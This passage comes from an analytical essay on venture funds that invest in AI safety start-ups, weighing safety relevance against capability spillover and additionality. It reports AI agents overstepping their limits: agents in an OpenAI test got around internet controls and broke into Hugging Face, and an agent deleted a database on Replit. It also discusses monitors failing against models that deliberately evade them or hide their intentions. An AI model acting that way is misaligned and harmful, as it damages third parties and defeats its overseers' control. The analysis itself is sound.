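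*Commercial promise* is the chance that the company becomes valuable enough to matter to the fund. How valuable that is depends on the fund's size and the share it owns. Commercial promise also affects safety, because a product can't protect people if nobody buys it. Ralston argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety and profit don't have to conflict. But the notes to his interview with Sure Ventures include a warning that start-ups with a mission still need product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want.

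The three can be combined in a simple formula. Let p be the chance that the company succeeds, R the harm its product would then prevent, and S the harm that its spillover would then cause. If a failed company has no effect either way, the expected reduction in harm is

p × (R − S).

Nobody can measure R and S precisely, but the formula shows that a better chance of commercial success does not always make a company a better choice for these funds. It makes the investment more useful when R is larger than S, but more harmful when S is larger, even though an ordinary investor would like the company more.

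In January 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued for companies that sell safety products. A person considering a start-up for safety monitors raised a concern about spillover in response. They worried that such monitors might really be tools for making AI reliable enough to sell, and that without them companies might use less AI because they know it makes mistakes. They suggested asking whether the capabilities team of an AI company that cared about safety only for profit could build the same product.

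Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would plausibly make commercial AI more effective. But he thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at the labs work on full time, and he saw little harm in other developers writing code faster. He judged the risk low and the benefits high, and said Apollo had considered the matter in depth before deciding to build monitors. The questioner replied that not all of those hundreds of people worked on monitors, and that better monitors would make developing new models more profitable.

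Hobbhahn's answer is more convincing about power than about profit. One start-up probably has little effect on the labs' revenue. But the usual case for investing in monitors is that companies will deploy far more AI once they can supervise it. If that happens on the scale a venture fund needs, the effect on revenue may no longer be small. Hobbhahn also has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company sells monitors.

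A "yes" to the questioner's test should not automatically rule out an investment. If a lab would build the same monitor anyway, the start-up adds little spillover but also little safety. An independent company might still build a better version, such as one that works on several labs' models or gives the customer evidence the lab would rather not publish.

### Six hard cases

The funds publish no scores, so the ratings below are rough judgments. Each assumes a typical product of its kind.

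| Product | Safety relevance | Capability spillover | Commercial promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for coding agents | high if it catches deliberate evasion, medium if it only catches mistakes | medium, mainly through profit | high |
| Interpretability company | high if it can reveal deception | medium to high | uncertain, though investors are eager |
| Proof of where AI computation runs | high if governments require it, otherwise low | low | depends on regulation |
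| Insurance and standards for AI agents | medium for ordinary accidents, low for catastrophes | low to medium, through wider use | medium to high |
| Forecasting tool | indirect and uncertain | high if it needs better general reasoning | medium |
| Compliance dashboard | low unless it changes what customers do | low | high |

A monitor for coding agents watches an AI system as it writes and runs code, and warns someone or blocks the action when something looks wrong. Incidents such as the deletion of a database by an agent on the coding service Replit give customers an obvious reason to buy one. But customers mostly encounter mistakes, so their feedback will mostly improve the monitor's ability to catch mistakes, rather than its ability to catch a model that hides what it is doing. A safety-motivated fund should therefore ask whether the company has tested its monitor against a model instructed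 to evade it. Price also matters because monitoring every action is only practical if it costs much less than running the agent. Seldon Lab advertised one team's monitoring techniques as better than Anthropic's Opus model at 1% of the cost, but didn't name the test.

Interpretability has the strongest claims to both high relevance and high spillover. If researchers could reliably see deception inside a model, they would not have to rely on its behavior during tests. But the same understanding lets developers adjust a model to perform better. Fifty Years proposes a company that would spread the cost of interpretability tools across many developers, sell subscriptions to regulated industries such as healthcare and defense, and charge for running the adjusted models. Those customers would mainly pay for models that behave as they want, which the company could provide without detecting deception.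 Goodfire's $150M round shows that investors expect a large market, but it is weaker evidence of demand for detecting deception than sales for that purpose would be.

Demand for Lucid Computing's product, which proves where computing hardware is located, depends more on politics than on customers' tastes. A government that limits exports of AI chips needs to know whether they stay where the buyer said they would, and a future treaty could require similar checks. Without such rules, few companies have a reason to pay for proof. The proof is also only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. TamperSec's founder argues that attackers can currently disable controls on a chip without anyone noticing, so Lucid's product may need one like TamperSec's to be fully effective. The spillover is small, though governments might allow more chip exports if they trusted the checks.

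AIUC's combination of insurance and standards could influence many companies at once. An insurer with good data charges careful customers less, which gives other customers a reason to improve. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* supports this model, though Armilla sells AI insurance itself. It also says that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing and that most policies don't explicitly mention AI. An insurer that can't measure the risk may compete on price instead, and then its standard would do little to make companies safer. Insurance also gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the insurer.

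A forecasting tool might help governments prepare for dangerous AI, and SAIF called for "superhuman" ones in its launch list. It might just as easily help a hedge fund, and a lab's capabilities team would be glad to build it, because predicting events well takes general reasoning. Mythos requires that a company be able to survive much more capable AI, and a start-up whose forecasts come from adapting a general model might not, since it could lose its customers when the next model forecasts equally well without adaptation. A fund should probably back such a company for safety reasons only if the company has a specific plan to get its forecasts to people who make decisions about AI.

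A compliance dashboard collects the documents a company needs to show that it followed the rules. The rules create demand, so the business may grow steadily, and both Juniper and SAIF name compliance among their interests. But a record of a test reduces harm only if the test was good and someone acts on the result. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* contrasts high-quality assurance with "performative compliance", which an ordinary dashboard can easily produce. A fund could ask whether the dashboard stops a customer from launching a system that fails its tests. If it doesn't, the fund has much the same reasons to invest as an ordinary AI investor.

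### Where two reasonable funds would disagree

Suppose two funds agree that a coding-agent monitor has a 20% chance of success and would prevent six units of harm if it succeeded. They disagree about the spillover, which is the harm its success would cause by making AI more profitable. The first fund thinks this harm is small and sets it at two units, so it expects a benefit of 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8 units and invests. The second believes that faster progress leaves too little time to make powerful systems safe, and sets the spillover at eight units. It expects 0.2 × (6 − 8) = −0.4 units and declines. If a large customer signs up and the chance of success doubles to 40%, the first fund's estimate rises to 1.6 units and the second's falls to −0.8, which widens the gap between them.

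Investigating the company further would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about whether faster AI development is harmful. Other disagreements could be settled by events. Two funds may agree completely about what Lucid's product could do, but one invests because it expects governments to require location checks within a few years, while the other passes because it expects them not to act before it has to sell its shares.

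Funds can also disagree about a company because of their size. If TamperSec sold its boxes to only a few dozen data centers, it might satisfy a small fund but not a large one.

### The effect of requiring a for-profit company

These judgments apply only to organizations that can sell shares, and much safety work happens in organizations that can't. Catalyze let founders choose between a nonprofit and a for-profit structure. Of ten organizations in its winter program, three had chosen to be for-profit, and seven were nonprofits or expected to be. Three of those seven were considering a for-profit option or expected to be open to one soon.

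The for-profit group was not obviously more relevant to safety than the others. It included Thibodeau's company, TamperSec, and Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice to build models of whole brains. The others included Wiser Human, which tests whether AI models can get around safeguards, and More Light, which protects people who report wrongdoing at frontier labs. More Light wanted about $700,000 for its first year, including money for legal and security experts and an emergency fund. The people it protects are unlikely to pay enough to give investors a return, so a venture fund would have to reject it however valuable its work was.

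Luthien, another of the nonprofits, planned to turn AI control research into tools for companies. It had a seed grant and was seeking $500,000 to hire engineers. About a year later it joined Seldon's second program, which accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien gave this as one reason for moving its work into a public benefit corporation. It also said that grants moved more slowly than the market, that it was still waiting for a decision on its tax status, and that companies were adopting coding agents so quickly that it had to release products soon. It handled its existing grants case by case with each funder.

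Luthien's conversion shows that a for-profit requirement can change organizations as well as filter applicants. Luthien's original goal was to have effective controls in place when someone deploys highly dangerous AI. As a company, it has a stronger reason to make what users of coding agents will buy now. Those products may be a good way to develop the controls, and real customers will expose problems that a research project would miss. But if customers prefer a simple tool that catches mistakes, Luthien will have to choose between building that tool and working on the harder problem it began with.

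The founders anticipated some of this pressure. They signed pledges to the mission and were considering shares that would give them seven times the normal votes. Luthien's charter also lets an independent body elect a director to guard the mission, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline for it. Seldon therefore had to rely largely on the founders when it accepted Luthien.

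A funder can give researchers more time to choose between a company and a nonprofit. Halcyon makes grants as well as investments, so it can support useful work with no prospect of sales. Hobbhahn has suggested paying researchers for six months while they find out whether their work could become a product, then treating the money as an investment if they start a company and as a donation if they start a nonprofit. An ordinary venture fund would struggle to offer this because its limited partners expect shares for their money, but a foundation or a fund with suitable terms could. The researchers would still know that a company could raise much more capital than a nonprofit, and that could influence what they find.

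## Whether what is profitable is also what makes AI safer

A venture fund can support safety work only if the work turns into a company with customers, so the fund's manager needs a reason to think that the products customers buy also reduce harm. Geoff Ralston of SAIF and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research have each offered one. Ralston was answering people in Silicon Valley who treat safety as the enemy of progress, and he hoped to win them over by making safety profitable. Hobbhahn wrote *The case for AGI safety products* for researchers who might start companies, and published it as Apollo became a public benefit corporation. He uses AGI to mean systems that can carry out research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.

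Together their case has four premises:

1. Customers will pay for products that make AI safer.
2. Those products also reduce the gravest risks, such as a powerful system escaping human control.
3. Revenue and investors' capital speed up the work.
4. Founders who care about the gravest risks will build better safety products than founders who only want profit.

If customers mainly want products that do little about the gravest risks, then more capital only helps a company do the wrong thing faster.

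### Will customers pay for safety?

Ralston compares AI with aviation. He argues that the estimated five billion passengers who boarded planes in a single year did so without a second thought because decades of work had made flying safe. Safety clearly helped the airlines grow, but it didn't come from passengers choosing safer airlines. In the United States, an airline can't carry passengers in a type of plane that the Federal Aviation Administration hasn't certified, and government investigators publish the causes of crashes. A crash also kills the airline's own customers, and everyone knows whose plane it was, whereas the victims of a weapon made with an AI system may never have bought anything from its developer. Aviation also improved through the study of many separate accidents, which doesn't work for a disaster that has to be prevented the first time.

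Ralston finds a closer parallel in cybersecurity, which companies buy largely by choice. He calls it a $300B industry, which is somewhat high. The research firm Gartner (2025) put worldwide information security spending at $213B for 2025. Its newer forecast, summarized by Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5B for 2026 and $372.8B for 2030, so spending would pass $300B in about 2028. A company buys security to protect itself, and it will spend up to roughly what a break-in would cost it. The people whose data leaks also lose something, but the company takes their loss into account only as far as lawsuits, fines or lost sales make it pay.

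Spending on protection for AI systems is still small. Gartner (2026) expects it to reach $2.8B in 2026, 83% more than the year before, and almost $7.7B in 2028. Hobbhahn suggests that AI safety could become a huge market, much as IT security is 5–10% of the IT market. Gartner's January forecast for all AI spending in 2026, as reported by Software Strategies Blog (2026), was $2.52 trillion, with more than half for infrastructure and $452.5B for AI software. Spending on securing AI is about 0.6% of the software figure alone, and that share would have to grow eightfold to reach the bottom of Hobbhahn's range. He allows that the market could be much smaller than his comparison suggests if making AI safe turns out to be easy, or much larger if safety becomes the only thing preventing wider use.

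Gartner's largest named segment is application security ($508M), followed by usage control ($433M), governance platforms ($275M) and gateways ($251M), the checkpoints that a company's requests to AI models pass through. Nearly half the total falls under "other". Tests for whether a model deceives its developers don't clearly fit any named segment, though some of the "other" spending may pay for them.

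Companies in this market report very fast growth. The figures below come from announcements by WitnessAI (2026), Alice (2026) and Pretxt, and from figures that companies gave to the press, as reported in Market Business News' *Rein Security raises $25 million to protect enterprise AI agents* and the Los Angeles Times' *Kindo Raises $30 Million to Give Enterprises Central Control Over AI Agents* (2026).

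| Company | Latest round | Growth or revenue reported | What customers buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WitnessAI | $58M, January 2026 | recurring revenue up more than 500% in a year | monitoring of AI use by staff and agents, blocking of malicious prompts |
| Alice | $140M, August 2026 | close to $100M in annual recurring revenue | attacks on models before release, monitoring afterwards |
| Rein Security | $25M, October 2026 | revenue up eightfold since January | controls on agents while they work |
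| Pretxt | $5M, November 2026 | none | software that keeps agents to the buyer's business rules |
| Kindo | $30M, December 2026 | revenue up about 800% in a year | one place to control all of a company's agents |

Only Alice gives its revenue as an amount. The others give only growth rates, and a company that grew from $100,000 to $900,000 could report one just as impressive. Alice's figure includes its older business of tracking fraud and extremism for platforms such as TikTok and Amazon, and the company doesn't say how much comes from AI. Alice is still the best evidence in the table that AI developers themselves pay for safety work, since it says it works with eight of the ten leading AI labs and names Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

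Investors have become more interested in AI safety. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), from a firm that sells market reports, counts $369M of equity funding for AI safety companies in 2024, $626M in 2025 and $439M in the first five months of 2026. Three rounds made up 81.5% of the 2026 total: $150M each for Goodfire and LMArena, and $58M for WitnessAI. LMArena is best known for ranking models by which answers users prefer, which is only loosely related to safety. Without it, the 2026 total is $289M, still three times the $96M raised in the same months of 2025. These sums reflect what investors expect customers to buy later.

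Sellers often present safety as a way to use more AI. Promptfoo sells software that attacks a customer's AI applications to find weaknesses. Its chief executive, Ian Webster, called security "the largest blocker" for companies trying to release such applications, according to SVDaily's *Promptfoo Rakes In $18.4 Million Series A* (2025). An investor in WitnessAI likewise said that doubt was the main barrier to adoption. Customers held back by these concerns have a good reason to pay, but that reason is also a source of capability spillover.

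### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. If visible harm makes people buy protection, demand for it should have jumped afterward.

Most of the evidence on what happened after the break-in comes from the stock market. News Anyway's *Citrini Research Tips Cybersecurity Stocks for the Agentic AI Era* (2026) reports that Citrini Research, a market research firm, cited the break-in when it recommended cybersecurity shares in August. Citrini wrote that "customers are redirecting budgets toward IT security", but the article gives no figures for those budgets. Later that month, the security companies Okta and CrowdStrike beat forecasts and raised their own, and their shares rose 28.6% and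 20.5% in a day, *700个AI Agent密谋叛乱，网络安全的春天来了？* (张, 2026) reports. Both companies' quarters had ended on 31 July, within weeks of the break-in, so most of the sales in those results probably came before customers could react. The raised forecasts are better evidence of a reaction, though they may reflect other causes too.

The rise in security shares also started well before July. According to The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks*, a group of these shares tracked by Goldman Sachs had roughly doubled since early April, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. In one week in September, the start-ups Cyera and Island each raised $400M. Island said its recurring revenue had doubled every year since 2022, so the incidents can't explain most of its growth.

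Even if the incidents increased sales, the buyers were mostly protecting themselves from other people's agents. A company in Hugging Face's position can buy better defenses, but only OpenAI could have installed a better monitor on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. More spending by potential victims benefits Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, but it is weak evidence that developers will buy more oversight of their own systems.

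Spending on AI security was slower to develop in China. Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026) found that most Chinese companies had not yet used AI in their business, so they had no budget for securing it. People in the industry expected large-scale buying only after companies suffered real losses or regulators imposed a compulsory standard, like the certification China already requires for many products.

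### Demand created by law

Illinois has come closest to making developers buy outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, made it the third state to place safety obligations on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California and New York laws, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, generally have developers assess and disclose how they manage risk (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Developers can do much of that with their own staff.

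The Illinois audits won't bring in money soon. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement starts a year later. The audits will also have few customers. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) says the law directly covers a narrow set of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even though Airia sells AI governance software and would benefit from a broader reading.

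If ten developers each paid $3M a year for an audit, auditors would earn $30M in total. At a valuation of ten times revenue, they would together be worth $300M, while the example fund of $50M needs its companies to sell for $3.5B. The law could support a few good audit firms, but most venture investors would not find auditing attractive unless many more companies had to buy audits or chose to. Similar laws in other states might not add much demand, because one audit could satisfy several states if their rules match closely enough. Industry lobbyists urged lawmakers toward what CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* calls a "de facto" national standard.

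It is also uncertain how much the audits will improve safety. Auditors have to determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. A developer with a weak protocol could pass by following it. The developer also hires the auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The law does set rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, and publication gives outsiders a chance to notice weak protocols.

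### Do these products reduce the gravest risks?

Hobbhahn considers this the main question. He thinks safety companies are a reasonable idea if the incentives customers create are close enough to the aim of reducing extreme risks, but harmful otherwise, because they pull people away from more useful work.

Hobbhahn has two reasons for thinking the commercial and safety incentives can be close enough. He expects the first AI systems capable of automating research to be scaled-up versions of current ones, with similar designs and much longer training on harder tasks. In that case, developers could adapt today's tests and monitors instead of starting again. Even if people can no longer follow a future model's reasoning, the model will probably still write code and use other software, and a monitor can check both. He also thinks some solutions to common problems will work on rare and dangerous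 ones. For example, when a company limits the access of each user and program to keep out thieves, it also limits the access of a model with harmful goals of its own.

Hobbhahn acknowledges that anyone who rejects the first of these expectations, for instance because they think safety depends on theoretical breakthroughs, has little reason to accept the rest of the argument. He considers monitoring the most promising product but admits that nobody has yet verified this view in practice.

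How much commercial work carries over to AI safety depends on the product. Kindo's software checks and records every request an agent makes for data or tools, and lets staff take over an agent that goes wrong. This works the same way whatever the cause of the misbehavior, so it could restrain a deceptive agent as well as a confused one. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face also got past controls, so Kindo's approach only works if its controls hold against an agent that is trying to get around them. Alice attacks models with malicious prompts, which should help most against people who misuse AI and less against a model that deceives its developers. Pretxt's software stops a customer service agent from promising a refund that the company hasn't approved. That is useful to the company but would do little to expose a deceptive model, which would be careful about refunds to avoid suspicion.

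An essay by Carol and a co-author from the funding platform Manifund favors for-profit companies, but it helps explain why customers may not pay for the protection that matters most. Companies get paid only for excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from people who don't pay, and only by users who can afford them. A monitor that protects a bank's database is excludable, but protection from a catastrophe isn't, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid.

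Suppose a bank is choosing between two monitors for AI agents. The first would save the bank $10M in expected losses and would also save outsiders $100M by stopping agents from attacking other companies' systems. The second would save the bank $12M and do nothing for anyone else. The bank would pay up to $10M for the first and up to $12M for the second, so a company that builds what its customers will pay most for would build the second, even though the first does about nine times as much good overall.

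Lawmakers could change the bank's choice by making it pay for harm that its agents cause to outsiders. If it had to pay for half of that harm, the monitor that protects everyone would be worth up to $60M to it. So the objection is strongest where companies don't have to pay for harming others, and in catastrophes, where the company responsible would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

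Ralston partly accepts this. He says that some of the gravest dangers "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", such as existential threats from AI systems with the wrong goals, governments that entrench themselves through surveillance, and societies in which people can no longer agree on what is real. For these he wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. This is a large concession, because SAIF, the fund he founded, has been moving toward catastrophic risks, where he expects the profit motive to help less. SAIF can still look for companies that reduce parts of those risks, such as firms that secure data centers or detect biological threats.

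### Do revenue and capital speed up the work?

Hobbhahn compares AI safety with solar power, which first needed scientific discoveries and later factories and customers. He thinks some kinds of safety work have reached the point where customers teach a team at least as much as further research would. Companies that use an AI agent monitor every day show its makers how real agents fail and give them data that a research group would struggle to get.

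He argues for capital because he wants to automate more safety work, with AI systems designing and running safety tests, attacking models and monitoring agents. When he wrote, too much of this still needed human help, but he expected that a group could usefully spend $10M to $100M on computing for it in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that venture investors, on average, provide such sums much faster than charitable funders.

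Carol's essay adds that a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between funding rounds to learn whether its donors are satisfied, while a company can learn from its sales within days. It also compares the tax advantage of donations with a company's chance to grow. A donor who pays 37% tax can give 59% more if the gift is deductible, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.37) = 1.59. The essay claims that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth far more than that. For a company that otherwise stays the same size, the expected gain is actually 90%, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The company does better on average, but nine times out of ten it ends up smaller than the nonprofit would have been. An investor with many companies can accept those odds more easily than a researcher with one project.

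In the comments, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, objected that far more charitable money may soon be available, which would make this an unusually good time to start an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that more money would help much because she suspected that grantmakers were slow mainly because they feared funding something harmful or low-quality. A venture investor who worries less about this can decide faster, but a safety-motivated fund should share the fear.

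Other critics think the comparison puts too much weight on speed. Nonprofits also have to please their funders, but donors usually want to improve the world, while customers want to solve their own problems. These critics argue that a company can raise far more money than a nonprofit and still achieve less, because it may be working quickly on the wrong things. They conclude that people who want to work on AI safety should try to start a nonprofit first, and consider a company if the few donors who could afford the work turn them down.

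Defenders of for-profit work reply that researchers on grants can also go in the wrong direction for years without anyone noticing, while still publishing papers and pleasing grantmakers, whereas a company finds out when nobody buys its product. This is a fair criticism of some research groups. But sales show only that customers want the product. Customers of a coding-agent monitor, for example, mostly report ordinary mistakes, so the company has to test for deliberate deception on its own initiative.

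### Do mission-driven founders do it better?

If safety products are profitable, companies with no interest in catastrophic risk will eventually sell them. People who care about it could then work on problems that nobody will pay to solve. Hobbhahn answers that such markets often don't appear until someone creates them, and that waiting for purely commercial companies could take years. He adds that the people who understand the subject best mostly work at nonprofits or AI labs, and a purely commercial company would find it hard to replace their experience. Such a company would also tend to respond to harm after it happened, whereas catastrophic risks have to be prevented.

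His answer is weaker for products that limit what ordinary agents can do. Rein Security, Kindo and WitnessAI already compete in that market, and most of their investors are venture firms or large companies looking for returns. Gartner expects many more start-ups to enter parts of the market and larger security companies to buy them. Few customers are asking for tests of whether a model hides its intentions, so founders who know why those tests matter may make more of a difference by working on them. Even these tests don't always require a company. Hobbhahn praises Inspect and Docent, two tools for testing and observing AI systems, which came from organizations without shareholders.

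He also thinks founders need a mission to resist being "pulled sideways", his phrase for what happens when a company follows profit away from its purpose. He gives several examples:

- A company sells safety tests to AI labs, which then offer more money for tests of how capable their models are, or for practice tasks to train them on.
- A company's monitors turn out to be useful for analyzing what models can do, and it moves more of its staff to that.
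- The labs are too small a market, so a company that built tools for them turns to ordinary businesses, whose needs have no clear connection to future risks.

A founder can nearly always find a reason why the profitable choice will help safety in the end. For example, selling training tasks funds safety research, and building monitors that catch ordinary mistakes may teach the team to build better monitors in general. Such reasons are sometimes true, but Hobbhahn recognizes that good intentions may not be enough, and he lists his own motivated reasoning among his worries. A founder who cares about safety may even be better than a purely commercial one at inventing such reasons, because they need to convince themselves as well as their investors.

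One reader of his essay thought founders should worry less about drifting. The reader pointed out that many successful start-ups changed their product at least once, so a founder could first build whatever sells, then build the safety product a year later with more money and a larger team. That could work, but by then the company will have staff and investors who joined for the product that sells. The founder will need their support, or at least enough control to proceed without it.

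Some people who follow AI safety say that companies founded to make AI safer almost always end up making things worse. Their main examples are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now competes to build the most capable models. Defenders reply that a few examples don't establish a pattern, and that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

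Both companies are frontier labs, so they are poor evidence about start-ups that sell monitors or audits. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of capital, which a lab can raise only by selling powerful models. A small company that sells safety tests faces weaker versions of the same pressures, and most such companies are too young to have a record. Legal protections against mission drift may help, but investors in these companies are relying mostly on their judgment of the founders.

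### Work that customers won't buy

Hobbhahn would leave several kinds of work to nonprofits and governments. He thinks looking for customers would harm theoretical research, since a theorist with no product would have to change subjects to find one. He says much the same about most work on AI governance, although consultants might sell some of it. Other research could make a small profit but never grow enough for investors, and he suggests doing it in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger company.

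LawZero is a nonprofit that has received public money. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, launched it in June 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. Most AI companies are building agents that pursue goals and act by themselves, but Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own and to give answers based on evidence (LawZero, 2026). LawZero hopes to use it to check the actions of other companies' agents and to speed up scientific research.

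A company might one day sell such a checker, but LawZero first has to develop a new kind of AI, which may not work. LawZero started with US$30M and had raised more than US$35M by August 2025, when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said the government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was raising money to expand to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

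In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300M. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150M and Germany's at €100M (slightly more than C$160M). The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. LawZero is getting the large amounts of computing that Hobbhahn thought would be easier to fund through investors, without giving up any shares.

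LawZero does have to keep the support of two governments, although it chose to be a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", as BetaKit reports. The ministers who announced the money spoke about safety, but also about jobs, competitive industries and national control over technology. Those aims fit LawZero's plans for now, since it is building its computing facilities in Canada with Canadian companies. They could conflict with safety later, for instance if a minister wanted to keep a result at home that would be safer to share with every country. A change of government could also end the support even if the research was going well.

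Governments can also support both kinds of organization at once. In July 2025, Canada joined a British program for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The program offers grants of up to C$1.8M, access to computing, and venture capital from private funders for commercial solutions (Government of Canada, 2025). A theorist can therefore apply for a grant without inventing a product.

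## What a safety-motivated investor adds, and what return it gives up

Even when a product reduces harm and customers pay for it, its investor may have made no difference, because someone else would have put in the same money. *Additionality* is the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. The term comes from international development and carbon markets. Much of the thinking about it concerns impact investing, which means investing for a social or environmental benefit as well as a return.

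### The company's impact and the investor's

*When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Brest and Born, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of impact. *Enterprise impact* is the social value of what the company does. *Investment impact* is what a particular investor's money contributes to that value. *Nonmonetary impact* is anything other than money that investors and others contribute, such as advice.

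A company has enterprise impact only if it produces results that would not have happened anyway. Brest and Born give the example of a company that makes anti-malaria bed nets. The number of nets it makes is its output, but a vaccination campaign at the same time may have caused any fall in malaria. For a company that monitors AI agents, the number of customers is an output, and the attacks or accidents its monitors prevent are the outcome. If a large security firm would have sold those customers an equally good monitor, the company has little impact however many monitors it sells.

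An investment has impact only if it raises the quantity or quality of the company's social results above what they would otherwise have been. The company must be able to use more money productively, and the investor must provide more capital than the company would otherwise get, or provide it more cheaply. The formula p × (R − S) measures the expected harm that a company reduces after allowing for spillover. The investor's impact is only the part of that reduction that would not have happened without the investor.

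### What an investor can contribute

An investor can make a difference in several ways:

- **Money that others would not give.** Ordinary investors may not understand a product, or may find a $100,000 deal too small to justify the usual 118 hours of checking.
- **Better terms.** The investor may pay a higher price, wait longer for an exit, or let others get their money back first.
- **Earlier money.** If a company could have raised the same sum six months later, the investor adds no capital but does add six months of work.
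- **Advice.** SAIF's weekly office hours are an example.
- **Introductions** to customers, staff and later investors.
- **A signal to other investors.** The Packard Foundation bought $1M of shares in EcoTrust, a sustainable forestry firm, and then lent it $10M at low interest. Its main reason was to show ordinary investors that such forestry could be profitable.

Founders can get advice and introductions from fellowships and incubators that never invest. An investor's commitment can be a signal that attracts other investors, but the money it attracts is easy to count more than once. If five investors in a $10M round each claim to have attracted the whole round, they claim $50M in total.

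### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose a safety-motivated fund invests $2M in a company, and there is an 80% chance that another investor would have supplied the same amount on equal terms. Without the fund, the company would have a 20% chance of being $2M short, so the fund adds 0.2 × $2M = $0.4M of expected capital.

This assumes that the other investor would have left the company's plans alone. Say the company prevents ten units of harm if it gets the money and follows its plan, and none if it gets nothing. With an 80% chance of money from another investor, it would prevent 0.8 × 10 = 8 units on average without the fund, so the fund adds two. If the other investor would have steered the company toward a product that sells better but prevents only three units, the average without the fund falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units, and the fund adds 7.6.

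| What the replacement investor would have done | Harm prevented with the replacement | Expected harm prevented without the fund | Added by the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the plan alone | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Had a 25% chance of changing the product | 8.25 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Certainly changed the product | 3 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Found customers who raised the harm prevented to 14 | 14 | 11.2 | −1.2 |

The same $2M does nearly four times as much good if the other investor would certainly have changed the product. But an investor who doesn't lead the round usually has little power to change anything, so a small chance of that is more realistic. As the last row illustrates, an ordinary investor may be better for the company, and for safety, than a sympathetic one with few contacts.

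In the example, the fund displaces an ordinary investor in 80% of cases, and that investor may put the $2M into another safety company, a frontier lab or a food delivery app. If the fund had chosen a company with only a 30% chance of finding another investor, it would have added an expected $1.4M instead of $0.4M. A fund that cares about additionality should therefore lean toward companies that few others want to fund. That is awkward for a venture fund, since its companies will need other investors in later rounds.

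Nobody observes the 80%. The founder has seen the other offers and can estimate it best, but has no reason to tell an investor that its money was unnecessary.

### Apollo Research's seed round

Apollo Research left the nonprofit that had hosted it as its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Its announcement (Apollo Research, 2026) lists ten investors in its seed round but not the amount raised. Fifty Years led the round, joined by Juniper, Macroscopic, SAIF, three other firms and three individuals.

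Apollo called the round "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than it was raising. Another investor could presumably have taken SAIF's place, so SAIF, which usually invests $100,000, probably added close to zero capital in expectation.

The four safety-motivated investors may have mattered more as a group than individually. Suppose, for illustration, that Apollo wanted $10M and had offers of $14M, of which $9M came from safety-motivated funds. If one fund offering $1M had withdrawn, Apollo could still have raised the full $10M. If all the safety-motivated funds had withdrawn, it would have had only $5M. Whether the real round was like this depends on who was turned away, and Apollo hasn't said.

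Apollo said that it works with investors who understand and support its mission, so it probably had some choice of investors. Others might have pressed it to drop research that customers don't pay for. Apollo has limited that risk by reserving board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first, which also narrows the difference between a friendly investor and an unfriendly one.

The investors' money went mainly toward a product team that builds monitors for coding agents, while philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and research. The investors can therefore claim more credit for the monitors than for Apollo's most visible role since the round, assessing OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 to work inside the company as outside assessors.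 Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so an organization could get this role without venture capital.

### Goodfire's funding

Goodfire had more money from ordinary investors from the start. Its three announced rounds total $207M. The table draws on Deng (2024), *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

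| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Safety-motivated funds named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7M | Lightspeed | Juniper, Mythos |
| Series A, 2025 | $50M | Menlo | none |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150M | B Capital | Juniper |

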